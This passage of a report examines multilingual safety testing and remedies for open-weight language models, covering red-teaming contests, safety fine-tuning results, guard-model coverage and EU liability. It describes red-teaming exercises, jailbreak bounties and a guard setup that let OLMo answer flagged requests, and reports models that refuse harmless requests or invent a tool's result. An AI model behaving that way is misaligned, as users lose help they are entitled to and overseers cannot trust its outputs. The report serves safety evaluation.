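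Inuwa-Dutse followed the OpenAI contest's guidelines and used four of its five scoring headings, giving the faults 8 out of 10 for severity, 7 for breadth, 6 for novelty and 8 for reproducibility. The findings and scores are the author's own, not official results of the contest, and the paper doesn't say that Inuwa-Dutse entered it or that its judges saw the work. The 8 for reproducibility looks generous, because the contest's scale gives 5 for a fully scripted test and Inuwa-Dutse typed the questions into a website by hand.

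### DEF CON: attacking the model card

At the DEF CON exercise, hackers tested OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, Ai2's guard model. The organisers were more interested in whether the model card was accurate than in individual bad answers. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) published the reasons for this focus in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* on the day the exercise began.

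Companies' established process for handling reports of security holes in software suits language models badly. A model that refuses 99% of toxic requests will still produce an enormous number of toxic answers if enough people use it, and reporting each one separately would achieve little. The organisers therefore asked for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope.

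By that definition, most language models can't have flaws, because their cards give test scores without saying what the model is for. Suppose a company in South Africa replaces its human moderators with WildGuard, which then misses local insults. WildGuard's card gives toxicity scores but doesn't claim that the model can moderate South African posts, so the company can't show that any claim was false. As McGregor and colleagues put it, the use exists only in the user's mind "and there is nothing to report against".

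The charity would have the same difficulty with Phi-4-mini. Microsoft doesn't list Swahili as a supported language, so a wrong dose given in Swahili doesn't contradict the model card. Requiring developers to state intended uses would help with vague cards, but it would also reward developers for listing only a few, because people could then report fewer failures as contradicting the card. They could report even fewer if the developer declared a language out of scope, as Meta does with most languages for Llama 4.

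*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event where participants filed 200 reports on OLMo in two days. The organisers had written a model card that deliberately claimed too much, including that OLMo supported all common uses. The judges, who came from Ai2 and the safety-testing organisation UL Research Institutes, sent most of the reports back, usually for showing one bad answer instead of a pattern. They introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single cases and a $500 one for systematic flaws, then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them.

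The best single submission concerned legal advice. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how OLMo readily summarised laws that didn't exist when asked about them. One such answer could have been a fluke, so the judges asked for 20 different prompts. The organisers then added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and couldn't replace a qualified professional.

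This made the card more accurate but didn't make the model safer. Ai2 did learn of jailbreaks it hadn't accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit. While judging the reports, the panel also found that its own setup was too permissive. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. A downstream developer who combines a model with a guard model could easily make the same mistake.

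The event was much less useful for languages other than English. The same CSET author had earned a first bounty with an attack that involved Japanese and Korean, but on the second day the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble assessing other languages. That was understandable with 200 reports to review, but it meant that people couldn't submit faults they found in Japanese that day.

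The organisers advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. If the same advice applied to languages, a developer with no Swahili speakers should consider declaring Swahili unsupported. If it did so, the charity would know that Swahili was unsupported, but it would still have to do all the testing.

### Choosing a form

Contests are best at finding faults that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI gave no novelty points for repeating a known fault, so participants had a reason to look for new ones. But people who choose their own targets leave gaps in what gets tested. Even in the African challenge, where diversity counted for 20% of the score, more than half of the final tests were in two languages. A contest also can't show how often a model fails, because people submit only the failures.

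A structured exercise covers languages more evenly. IMDA set the same categories of bias for every country, so testing in a language did not depend on whether someone happened to be interested in it. Its testers still wrote their own questions for each model, and IMDA warns that the results therefore cannot be compared directly. The safety institutes used a common set of translated prompts, which allows better comparison but draws less on local knowledge.

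Volunteers can supply that knowledge, but they rarely have steady funding. The DEF CON organisers relied on volunteers to help participants improve their reports, two companies to keep the software running, and laptops from Google. They planned the event in three months and had to combine four software tools. These arrangements were enough for a weekend, but a downstream developer needs to retest its model every time it changes the weights, and may not find volunteers each time.

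The charity would probably do best with a small structured exercise. It could pay nurses to write a fixed set of questions and run them after each update, while keeping some time for open-ended exploration. A contest would make more sense for a group of charities that use the same model and want to know what they have all missed.

### Pay and distressing material

Most people who enter these contests earn nothing. Zindi offered five prizes, from $400 to $2,000, and allowed teams of up to four, so at most 20 of the 320 participants could have won money. Winners pay their own taxes, and Zindi deducts international transfer fees from prizes of $500 or more.

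The prize fund works out at $1.19 per test in the benchmark. Akinode and colleagues paid less, $0.50 for correcting and adapting a translated prompt, but they paid for every prompt. In a contest, someone can spend a month writing good tests in Wolof and get only points on a website. This may be a fair exchange for a student who wants to build a reputation, but it's a poor way to pay a nurse or a translator.

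The DEF CON payments averaged about $15 per participant, though one security engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of the total. McGregor and colleagues defend the small bounties, arguing that they kept people going. They believe the engineer, who was frustrated when the judges rejected his early reports, would have given up without the $50 payments. He went on to demonstrate several systematic flaws.

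IMDA credits the in-person testers and annotators by name but doesn't mention paying them. It found annotation the hardest part of the project. The annotators struggled to finish in the time available, and IMDA concludes that having several people review each answer in the regional languages would have helped. It advises future organisers to allow for the cost and time from the start.

There is less evidence about how red-teaming affects the people who do it. They have to read the material they are trying to prevent, and in the African benchmark, more than 500 tests (12%) cover violence, hate and harassment. Zindi's rules detail the penalties for cheating but don't mention support for participants who find the material upsetting. IMDA asked testers to draw out stereotypes about groups in their own countries. Its report warns readers about offensive content, but its guide for testers has no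 advice on dealing with it.

The Singapore format probably limited testers' exposure to disturbing material, because they asked everyday questions and worked on bias rather than on violence or abuse. AI judges can also spare people some of the reading, though they make more mistakes. Organisers can reduce the strain by letting testers refuse a topic without losing pay, limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and giving them someone to talk to. These measures cost little compared with the testing itself.

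### Who owns the results and who sets the agenda

Anyone may use the African challenge's data, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The charity can therefore use the tests for free, but so can a large company that wants to improve a product without paying the people who wrote them. GSMA argues that publishing the benchmark can help emerging standards reflect African users and languages, which would be much harder if the data were private.

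The rules also require the top three to assign the copyright in their "winning solution code" to Zindi. This looks like standard wording for software contests, and it's unclear how it applies to someone who wrote prompts in Yoruba. A community that runs its own exercise should decide beforehand who owns the copyright in the prompts and whether a developer may train a model on them.

Whoever pays for an exercise usually decides what it looks for. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, published two days after OpenAI's contest opened, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but objected that searching for new faults could distract from known ones, such as models' uneven performance across languages. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain how it decides which findings to act on, and whether they lead to real changes or only to documentation.

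OpenAI argues that the contest was worthwhile because it had already tested the model internally, and thousands of outsiders are more likely to find subtle or deeply hidden faults. This is a good reason to reward novelty, provided the developer has dealt with the obvious faults itself. But OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss doesn't list the languages used in its safety tests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI looked for the kind of fault that Inuwa-Dutse found in Hausa.

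*Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are entirely absent from safety evaluations and red-teaming. The African challenge has made that less true, since 45% of its tests are in those three languages. But its total prize fund was a hundredth of what OpenAI offered for finding faults in one model.

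The larger sums still go to other problems. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest, which focuses on jailbreaking AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Microsoft's new External Red Team Alliance may do more for neglected languages. In July, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced that the alliance would bring in universities and regional experts. But Microsoft presents the alliance as a way to strengthen frontier systems, so it may not extend to a model as small as Phi-4-mini.

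## Acting on the findings

When a model fails a test, the downstream developer can restrict what the product does, switch models, add a guard model, retrain the model or decide not to deploy it. The best choice depends on why the model failed. If it interpreted a dangerous request correctly and still answered it, more safety training or a guard model may help. If it failed to recognize a word, as seems to have happened with gpt-oss-20b and the Hausa name of a rat poison, it may need more training in the language instead.

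### Choosing a remedy

Restricting the product is usually the quickest fix. If the Tanzanian charity's app gives wrong doses in Swahili, the charity could stop the model from answering questions about medicines and show the relevant leaflet instead. Patients could no longer ask about their own case, but the app would be much less likely to give a wrong dose. The charity should build the restriction into the software, because a model may not reliably follow an instruction to avoid a subject.

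Switching models makes sense if another one does better in the same language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 200 harmful English requests and versions of them in 59 other languages. It also measured how often each model refused harmless requests with similar wording. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
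|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B, first version | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

A developer who tested only in English would rate OLMo as highly as gpt-oss-20b and reject Llama, although OLMo gave more than twice as many harmful answers as Llama in other languages. Qwen has the best balance here, but it refused 17% of the harmless requests in a second test. It also has about seven times as many parameters as Phi-4-mini, so the charity would need better hardware. Since these results are averages over many languages, the charity would have to run its own Swahili test before switching.

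A guard model leaves the main model unchanged, so a developer can add one quickly and replace it later. But it needs to work in the users' language, and many guard models don't. Retraining takes more data, hardware and testing, but it can fix problems that a guard model can't, such as a missing word.

If none of this brings the failures below the limit the charity's clinicians set before the test, the charity shouldn't deploy the app. The main argument for deploying it anyway is that patients may otherwise ask a general chatbot, which could be worse. That's a reason to test the chatbot too, but not to release an app the charity knows is dangerous.

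### Multilingual safety training, step by step

To train a model to refuse dangerous requests in Swahili, a developer needs examples in Swahili, and these are hard to get. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for such work, and AI models often refuse to translate harmful text. Neuwinger and colleagues, who also worked on Apertus, solved the second problem by separating the dangerous words from the rest of the request. They used the method to build a public dataset called MSafeTemp:

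1. They took 2,000 harmful English requests from an existing safety dataset.
2. An AI model replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance", which left a harmless template.
3. The model translated the templates, giving versions in 44 languages including English, and reworded each one twice.
4. It filled the blanks in three ways: with general harmful terms, with harmless terms, and with real local groups, institutions or events.
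5. A second AI model checked the templates, the translations and the finished requests.
6. The team fine-tuned several models to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. Ordinary instructions made up about three-quarters of the training mix, to preserve the models' other skills.
7. Each fine-tuned model then answered the requests several times. In a second round of training, it learned to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and helpful answers to needless refusals.

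For Apertus, 91% of the comparisons in the last step concerned harmless requests, because the fine-tuned model rarely gave a harmful answer to learn from. The second round therefore mostly corrected needless refusals. The next table gives each model's averages before training, after fine-tuning and after the second round, across all tested languages except English.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Maths score (%) |
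|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, first version | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

All three models became much safer, but their scores on an English-language maths test fell by between 7 and 16 points, which matters for any product that does calculations. OLMo also refused seven times as many harmless requests as before.

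The averages hide large differences between languages. These are the percentages of harmful answers in five African languages, before and after both rounds of training:

| Language | In the training data | Apertus | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 15.7 → 2.6 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 5.8 → 23.1 |
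| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

OLMo became much less safe in Amharic, even though the training data included Amharic. Perhaps it could barely process the language before, and the training improved its Amharic enough for it to answer the harmful requests. In Swahili it became very safe but refused 45% of harmless requests, up from 0.3%. Llama would suit the charity better, since its refusal rate for harmless requests in Swahili stayed just below 6%.

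On average, safety improved almost as much in the 16 languages missing from the training data as in the others. For Apertus, the rate of harmful answers in these languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Results were much worse in Hausa and Zulu, so a developer shouldn't rely on the average for a language it hasn't tested.

AI models did nearly all the writing, checking and judging in this study. Safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as needless may have been sensible. The rates also depend on the test. Atil and colleagues, who also used 200 HarmBench requests, found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 45% of them harmfully in Swahili, compared with 16.8% here.

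The team trained on 128 high-end processors, which the charity doesn't have. The charity could still mix some of the Swahili examples with its leaflets when it fine-tunes Phi-4-mini, though nobody has reported how well this works on that model.

Editing a model's weights directly takes less compute than retraining it, but the results are less consistent. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), editing reduced the number of harmful answers a very small Llama model gave in Thai from 69 to 30 out of 313. The number fell less in Bengali, from 179 to 144, and rose in Hebrew, from 109 to 115.

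### Why new training can undo old safety

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the answers in the training examples become more likely. It does nothing to preserve behaviour the examples don't contain. If the charity trains Phi-4-mini on questions and answers from its leaflets, every example trains it to answer. The model may then refuse less often in general, although nothing in the leaflets is harmful.

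Safety examples can also be a tiny part of the original training. Xu and colleagues report that only about 16,000 (0.4%) of the 3.7 million examples in Apertus 1.5's main fine-tuning stage were refusals. Most of the model's safety behaviour came from later stages.

The same thing happens to other skills. When the Apertus team fine-tuned the smaller model on short texts, its score for finding information in very long ones fell from 61.5% to 18.9%. Further training on long texts brought it back to 59.5%.

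Safety training can make a model less safe in another way. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning cut Apertus's harmful answers by more than two-thirds. But the model's score on a separate test of toxic language, where lower is better, rose from 4.7 to 11.7. The second round of training brought it down to 5.8. A developer who stopped after fine-tuning and repeated only the first test would have missed the problem.

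The charity should therefore repeat its whole test after every change to the weights, in English as well as Swahili, and include the harmless questions.

Adding refusals to the training data may help, but the data also needs similar requests that are harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues added about 25,000 short harmless requests because almost every other short request in their safety data ended in a refusal. Without them, a model might have learned to refuse requests because they were short, not because they were dangerous.

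### Do guard models exist for the languages that need them?

Upstream developers often recommend guard models for risks that their own training doesn't cover, as the Apertus team does for jailbreaks. But a guard model is itself a language model, and it works better in some languages than in others. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It doesn't support Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog or Vietnamese, which are among the 12 languages Llama 4 supports, even though Meta tested Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3.

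Other guard models cover more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that PolyGuard, from an academic team, covers 17 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119, but notes that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares several guard models on 29,053 answers in 17 languages. The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers that a guard model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

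| Guard model | Languages its developer reports | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 66 |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 119 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | No list for this task | 80 |

The last score comes from a separate comparison, so the lead over Qwen3Guard may not be real. More importantly for the charity, none of the 17 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. The guard model HaloGuard 2.0 stayed within 4.4 points of its English score in Arabic and in the European and East Asian languages, but dropped to 74 in Thai and 64 in Hindi. If a new guard model scores this low in Hindi, the charity shouldn't assume that a guard model will work well in Swahili.

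The F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a guard model makes. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that on two multilingual tests, over 95% of the user requests Llama Guard 3 flagged were harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful requests in one test and 29% in the other. If the charity's model would answer 30% of harmful requests, a guard model that caught 58% of those requests would reduce this to about 13%, while one that caught 29% would reduce it to about 21%.

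English scores can be very misleading on the second of those tests, a collection of toxic prompts called RTP-LX. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard, the guard model from the DEF CON exercise, has an F1 score of 94 in English but 17 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 scores only 38 in English and averages 42 overall, so language isn't the main reason for its low scores. Qwen3Guard scores 92 in English and about 84 across the less common languages. However, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages 30 of those languages together, so an adopter can't see how the model does in any one of them.

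Another reason for some caution about PolyGuard's results is that its 1.91 million training examples (*PolyGuard*, 2025) and the accompanying test were machine-translated from the same English dataset (*SalamahBench*, 2026). PolyGuard still has the best score on the requests in that test in *PGuard* (2026), but it may do less well on messages that people wrote in their own language.

gpt-oss-safeguard works differently. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model decides whether a text breaks it. This could suit the charity, which could simply forbid any answer that contains a dose. A guard model that looks for hate speech and violence would let a politely worded wrong dose through.

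There is little evidence that it works in Swahili. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in 14 languages, but it measured general knowledge rather than how well the models apply a policy. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI also warns that the models can be slow and need a lot of computing power. Even the smaller one has over five times as many parameters as Phi-4-mini, so the charity would spend more on checking answers than on producing them.

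Guard models also agree with each other less in low-resource languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues had Llama Guard 4 recheck gpt-oss-safeguard's labels, agreement was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in the low-resource languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relying on either model is therefore riskier in those languages, though the scores don't show which model was wrong.

The most relevant test for the charity is *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages. For this test, 155 experts wrote difficult questions in sensitive fields, including healthcare, and the team turned these into policies that reflect local circumstances. The team then tested eight guard models and seven general ones. It considers current guard models too focused on Western settings and well-resourced languages, and says they leave speakers of African languages exposed. The questions are public,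 so the charity could use those on health to compare guard models.

Many other languages have no such test. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 benchmarks for general ability. So an adopter may be able to learn how well a model handles a language but not whether a guard model can protect people who use that language.

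Guard models are therefore least proven in the languages where safety training is weakest. The charity can at least check one with little extra work, because people have already labelled the answers from its Swahili test as harmful or not. It can run the guard model on those answers and count the misses and false alarms.

### Reporting a fault upstream

The charity can protect its own patients without telling anyone else, but other people may be using Phi-4-mini in Swahili. A useful report to Microsoft would give the exact model version, the settings, the Swahili prompts with translations, and the number of failures and total attempts. The charity should also check whether the unmodified model has the same fault, since its own fine-tuning may have caused it.

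Microsoft invites feedback in its model card, and OpenAI has paid for reports through its contest. The Apertus project keeps its code and legal documents in public repositories on GitHub, where outsiders can usually report problems publicly. Swiss AI, the initiative behind Apertus, gives an email address in the first version's model card for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted material.

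Reports to the Apertus team have led to at least one clear fix. A month before releasing version 1.5, the team gave the models to 15 outside organisations. One of them, OnPrem.ai, investigated a fault in how the larger model used external tools. The model should have stopped to wait for a tool's result, but an incorrect setting let it continue and make one up. The team corrected the setting and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix before release, so everyone who downloaded the final version got it.

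Reports made after release have had less certain results. When users complained that the first version broke down in long conversations, the team added an automatic check for repetitive text to its tests. The check should help the team notice the problem in future versions, but testers still found similar breakdowns during the development of version 1.5. At DEF CON, the best report led to a warning in OLMo's model card. None of these cases involved a dangerous answer in a low-resource language, and neither the Singapore challenge nor the African one has reported a fix by a developer.

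A shared system for reporting faults could help. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once a fix is available. Public catalogues give each flaw a number so that the software's users can check whether it affects them. McGregor and colleagues tried to adapt parts of this process to language models at DEF CON.

The system for reporting faults would need some changes for open-weight models. If a charity runs its own copy of a Microsoft model, a repair by Microsoft wouldn't protect that copy, so the charity needs the warning as well as the repair. Several models may also have the same fault, which makes a shared catalogue more useful than a separate inbox at each company. To avoid helping attackers, the catalogue could publish the language, the type of harm and the affected versions, and give the prompts only to developers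 who need them for testing.

### Old copies and derived models

The Apertus team can reach some of the people who already have its model. Users have to log in and accept conditions to download version 1.5 from the official page, and the team can then send them updates. But the licence allows anyone to repost the model, and the team has no such contact with people who get it elsewhere.

Even people who hear about a new version may keep using the old one. Hack Apertus, a series of programming events running until May 2027, recommends the first 8-billion-parameter version alongside the two new models. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the old model gave harmful answers to 10.1% of translated requests and the new one to 1.9%. But the new one also refused 25.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.2%, so some developers may have a good reason not to switch.

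Some fixes can be distributed separately from the weights. Swiss AI's first model card describes a planned filter that would remove personal data from the model's answers. It strongly advises developers to download the latest version every six months, but says that none is available yet. Once released, the filter will protect people only in applications whose developers have downloaded it.

Derived models are harder to repair. The charity's model starts from Phi-4-mini's weights, so it probably has most of the same faults, though fine-tuning may remove some and add others. If Microsoft publishes a corrected version, the charity will have to fine-tune it on the leaflets again and repeat the tests, so it should keep its training data, its settings and a record of which version it used. Anyone who has compressed the charity's model for a cheaper phone will then have to redo that work too. In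 a family as large as Qwen, many of the people responsible for derived models will probably never do this.

Faults may also spread through training data. Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its developer, although Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would explain this. They suspect the cause is text written by other AI models, either on the web or in the worked examples used for training. They also cite research showing that one model can pick up another's traits from data that doesn't mention those traits. If a safety fault spread this way, it could appear in a model that shares no weights with the original and so wouldn't be on a list of derived models.

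## Who answers for harm in an untested language or use

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language nobody tested, the businesses that adapted it and offered it to users are more likely to have to pay than the original model's developer. A developer that gives its weights away has fairly few legal duties, and neither the EU nor the US directly requires it to test safety in each language. But courts have decided very few cases about chatbots, so some of these conclusions are predictions.

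The Tanzanian charity both fine-tunes its model and runs its own app. Responsibility is harder to settle when several organisations are involved, as in this invented case:

- An American company releases an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card lists Swahili as unsupported.
- A hosting site offers the model for download.
- A Belgian software firm fine-tunes the model on health leaflets and sells it as a chatbot under the firm's own name.
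- A clinic in Brussels buys the chatbot for its Swahili-speaking patients.

None of the four organisations has tested the model in Swahili. A mother asks the chatbot in Swahili how much paracetamol to give her two-year-old. It gives an adult dose, she follows the advice for two days, and the child suffers liver damage.

The mother would probably bring a claim against the clinic first, since it owes its patients reasonable care. The clinic knew that they would use the chatbot in Swahili, so buying it without asking whether anyone had tested it in Swahili looks careless. The clinic would be unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That decision doesn't bind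 a Belgian court, but it's hard to see why the same argument should succeed for a clinic.

The clinic could then try to recover the money from the firm under their contract, and the mother could also sue the firm directly. The firm chose the language, changed the weights and could have read the model card. Her case is weaker against the American company, which had warned that Swahili was unsupported and had no dealings with the clinic, and against the hosting site, which only stored the file.

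### What a model card and a licence can do

A sentence in a model card is mainly useful as evidence. If the card lists Swahili as unsupported, the firm can't easily claim the developer misled it, and the mother can argue the firm ignored a warning. But the sentence may also help her case against the developer, since it suggests the developer had considered the model's use in other languages.

The sentence can't take away the mother's rights, because she never agreed to it. Meta makes developers responsible for using Llama 4 in additional languages, but that can at most settle responsibility between Meta and a developer who has accepted the licence. The same applies to the disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences, which offer the model "as is" and exclude most liability. Depending on national law, they may stop the Belgian firm from suing the American company, but they don't bind a patient.

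Some developers go further and publish an acceptable use policy, which might forbid medical advice. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (21.2%) had a model card that referred to one. For 17.8% of the models, the policy was part of a custom licence, and for the other 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, it was a separate document. By contrast, 61.4% of the models had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0.

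A use policy conflicts with a licence like Apache 2.0, which gives everyone the right to use, change and share the model for any purpose. The licence also lists all the conditions for passing the model on, and obeying a separate policy isn't one of them. If the American company published a policy against medical use next to its Apache licence, the firm could reply that the licence gave it permission. Alibaba's Qwen models have this problem.

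Putting the policy into the licence removes that conflict, but Chae and colleagues point out other obstacles:

- Someone who never saw or accepted the policy may not be bound by it. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author. Model weights may not qualify, although no court has settled this.
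- The developer usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it may never learn of a breach.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached. This would make the rules clearer but help the mother only indirectly. If the firm breaks the policy, the developer may be able to end the firm's licence or sue it, but doesn't have to do either, and any damages would go to the developer.

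### What the EU's AI Act requires of each party

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets regulators fine companies but doesn't itself compensate injured people. It matters to the mother mainly because a company that has broken the Act will find it harder to convince a court that it was careful.

The act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under its own name. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU and to free models, if the release is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is still the provider, so the American company has these duties and the hosting site doesn't.

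According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Phi-4-mini, that gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²³, so even this small model is probably just above the threshold.

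Providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators
- tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The American company may therefore be exempt from the duty that would have helped the Belgian firm most. To qualify, it still has to publish information on how to use the model, which the Commission interprets as including the model's limitations. A model card that lists Swahili as unsupported might meet this requirement without reporting any safety results.

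The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. Llama 4's licence probably fails this test, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta, and the Commission lists such thresholds among the restrictions that disqualify a model. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights, if they don't unfairly target particular groups. A developer could perhaps ban unsupervised medical advice and keep the exemption. A ban on using the model in Swahili would be harder to defend, since it would exclude people because of their language.

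The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 90 times the estimate for Phi-4-mini, and the Commission can add smaller models. Their providers must red-team them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. But the tests are meant to find risks on the scale of the whole EU, so a provider could meet this duty without asking its model about paracetamol in Swahili.

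#### When fine-tuning creates new duties

The Belgian firm becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. To reach that threshold with a model like Phi-4-mini, the firm would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A million leaflets of 1,000 tokens each would total one billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that.

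This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety, since fine-tuning well below it can weaken a model's refusals. Even a firm that crosses it only has to document its own changes. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU could interpret the act differently.

The firm is also the provider of an AI system, the finished chatbot. Since August 2026, it has had to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI. It will have much heavier duties if the chatbot counts as "high-risk". That category includes emergency patient triage and some medical devices, so it could well cover a chatbot that decides which patients need urgent care, but may not cover one that only explains leaflets.

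The high-risk rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for triage systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

Once these rules apply, the firm will have to test a high-risk chatbot for its intended purpose. The act doesn't mention Swahili, but the firm would struggle to show that a Swahili triage service works without testing it in Swahili. The clinic will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the chatbot and keep the logs for at least six months. It must immediately report any serious incident it finds. It must also stop using the chatbot if it has reason to think that the chatbot is dangerous even when used as instructed.

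If the firm turns someone else's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, the amended act also requires the original provider to tell the firm about known failures and give it access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not become high-risk. A single sentence in the documentation can be enough, though "Swahili is unsupported" probably isn't specific enough to remove the duty.

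That rule covers complete systems. When a model becomes part of a high-risk system, the act requires the model's supplier and the firm building the system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. Suppliers of most free open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It isn't clear how this will work when a firm downloads the weights and never contacts the developer.

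#### How the Commission can enforce the act

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

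The Belgian firm has the right to complain to the Commission's AI Office if it thinks the American company has broken the act. But if the open-source exemption applies, the company had no duty to give the firm any test results, so the firm may have no grounds for a complaint. Providers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025, such as Phi-4-mini, also have until August 2027 to comply.

Technical standards could eventually specify some of the details, including which languages to test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, only one standard was ready, covering how companies manage quality.

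### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market on or after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. If the revised directive covers the firm's chatbot, the mother may be able to claim without proving that anyone was careless, but she would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her child. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that the directive makes this easier to prove. For example, a court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

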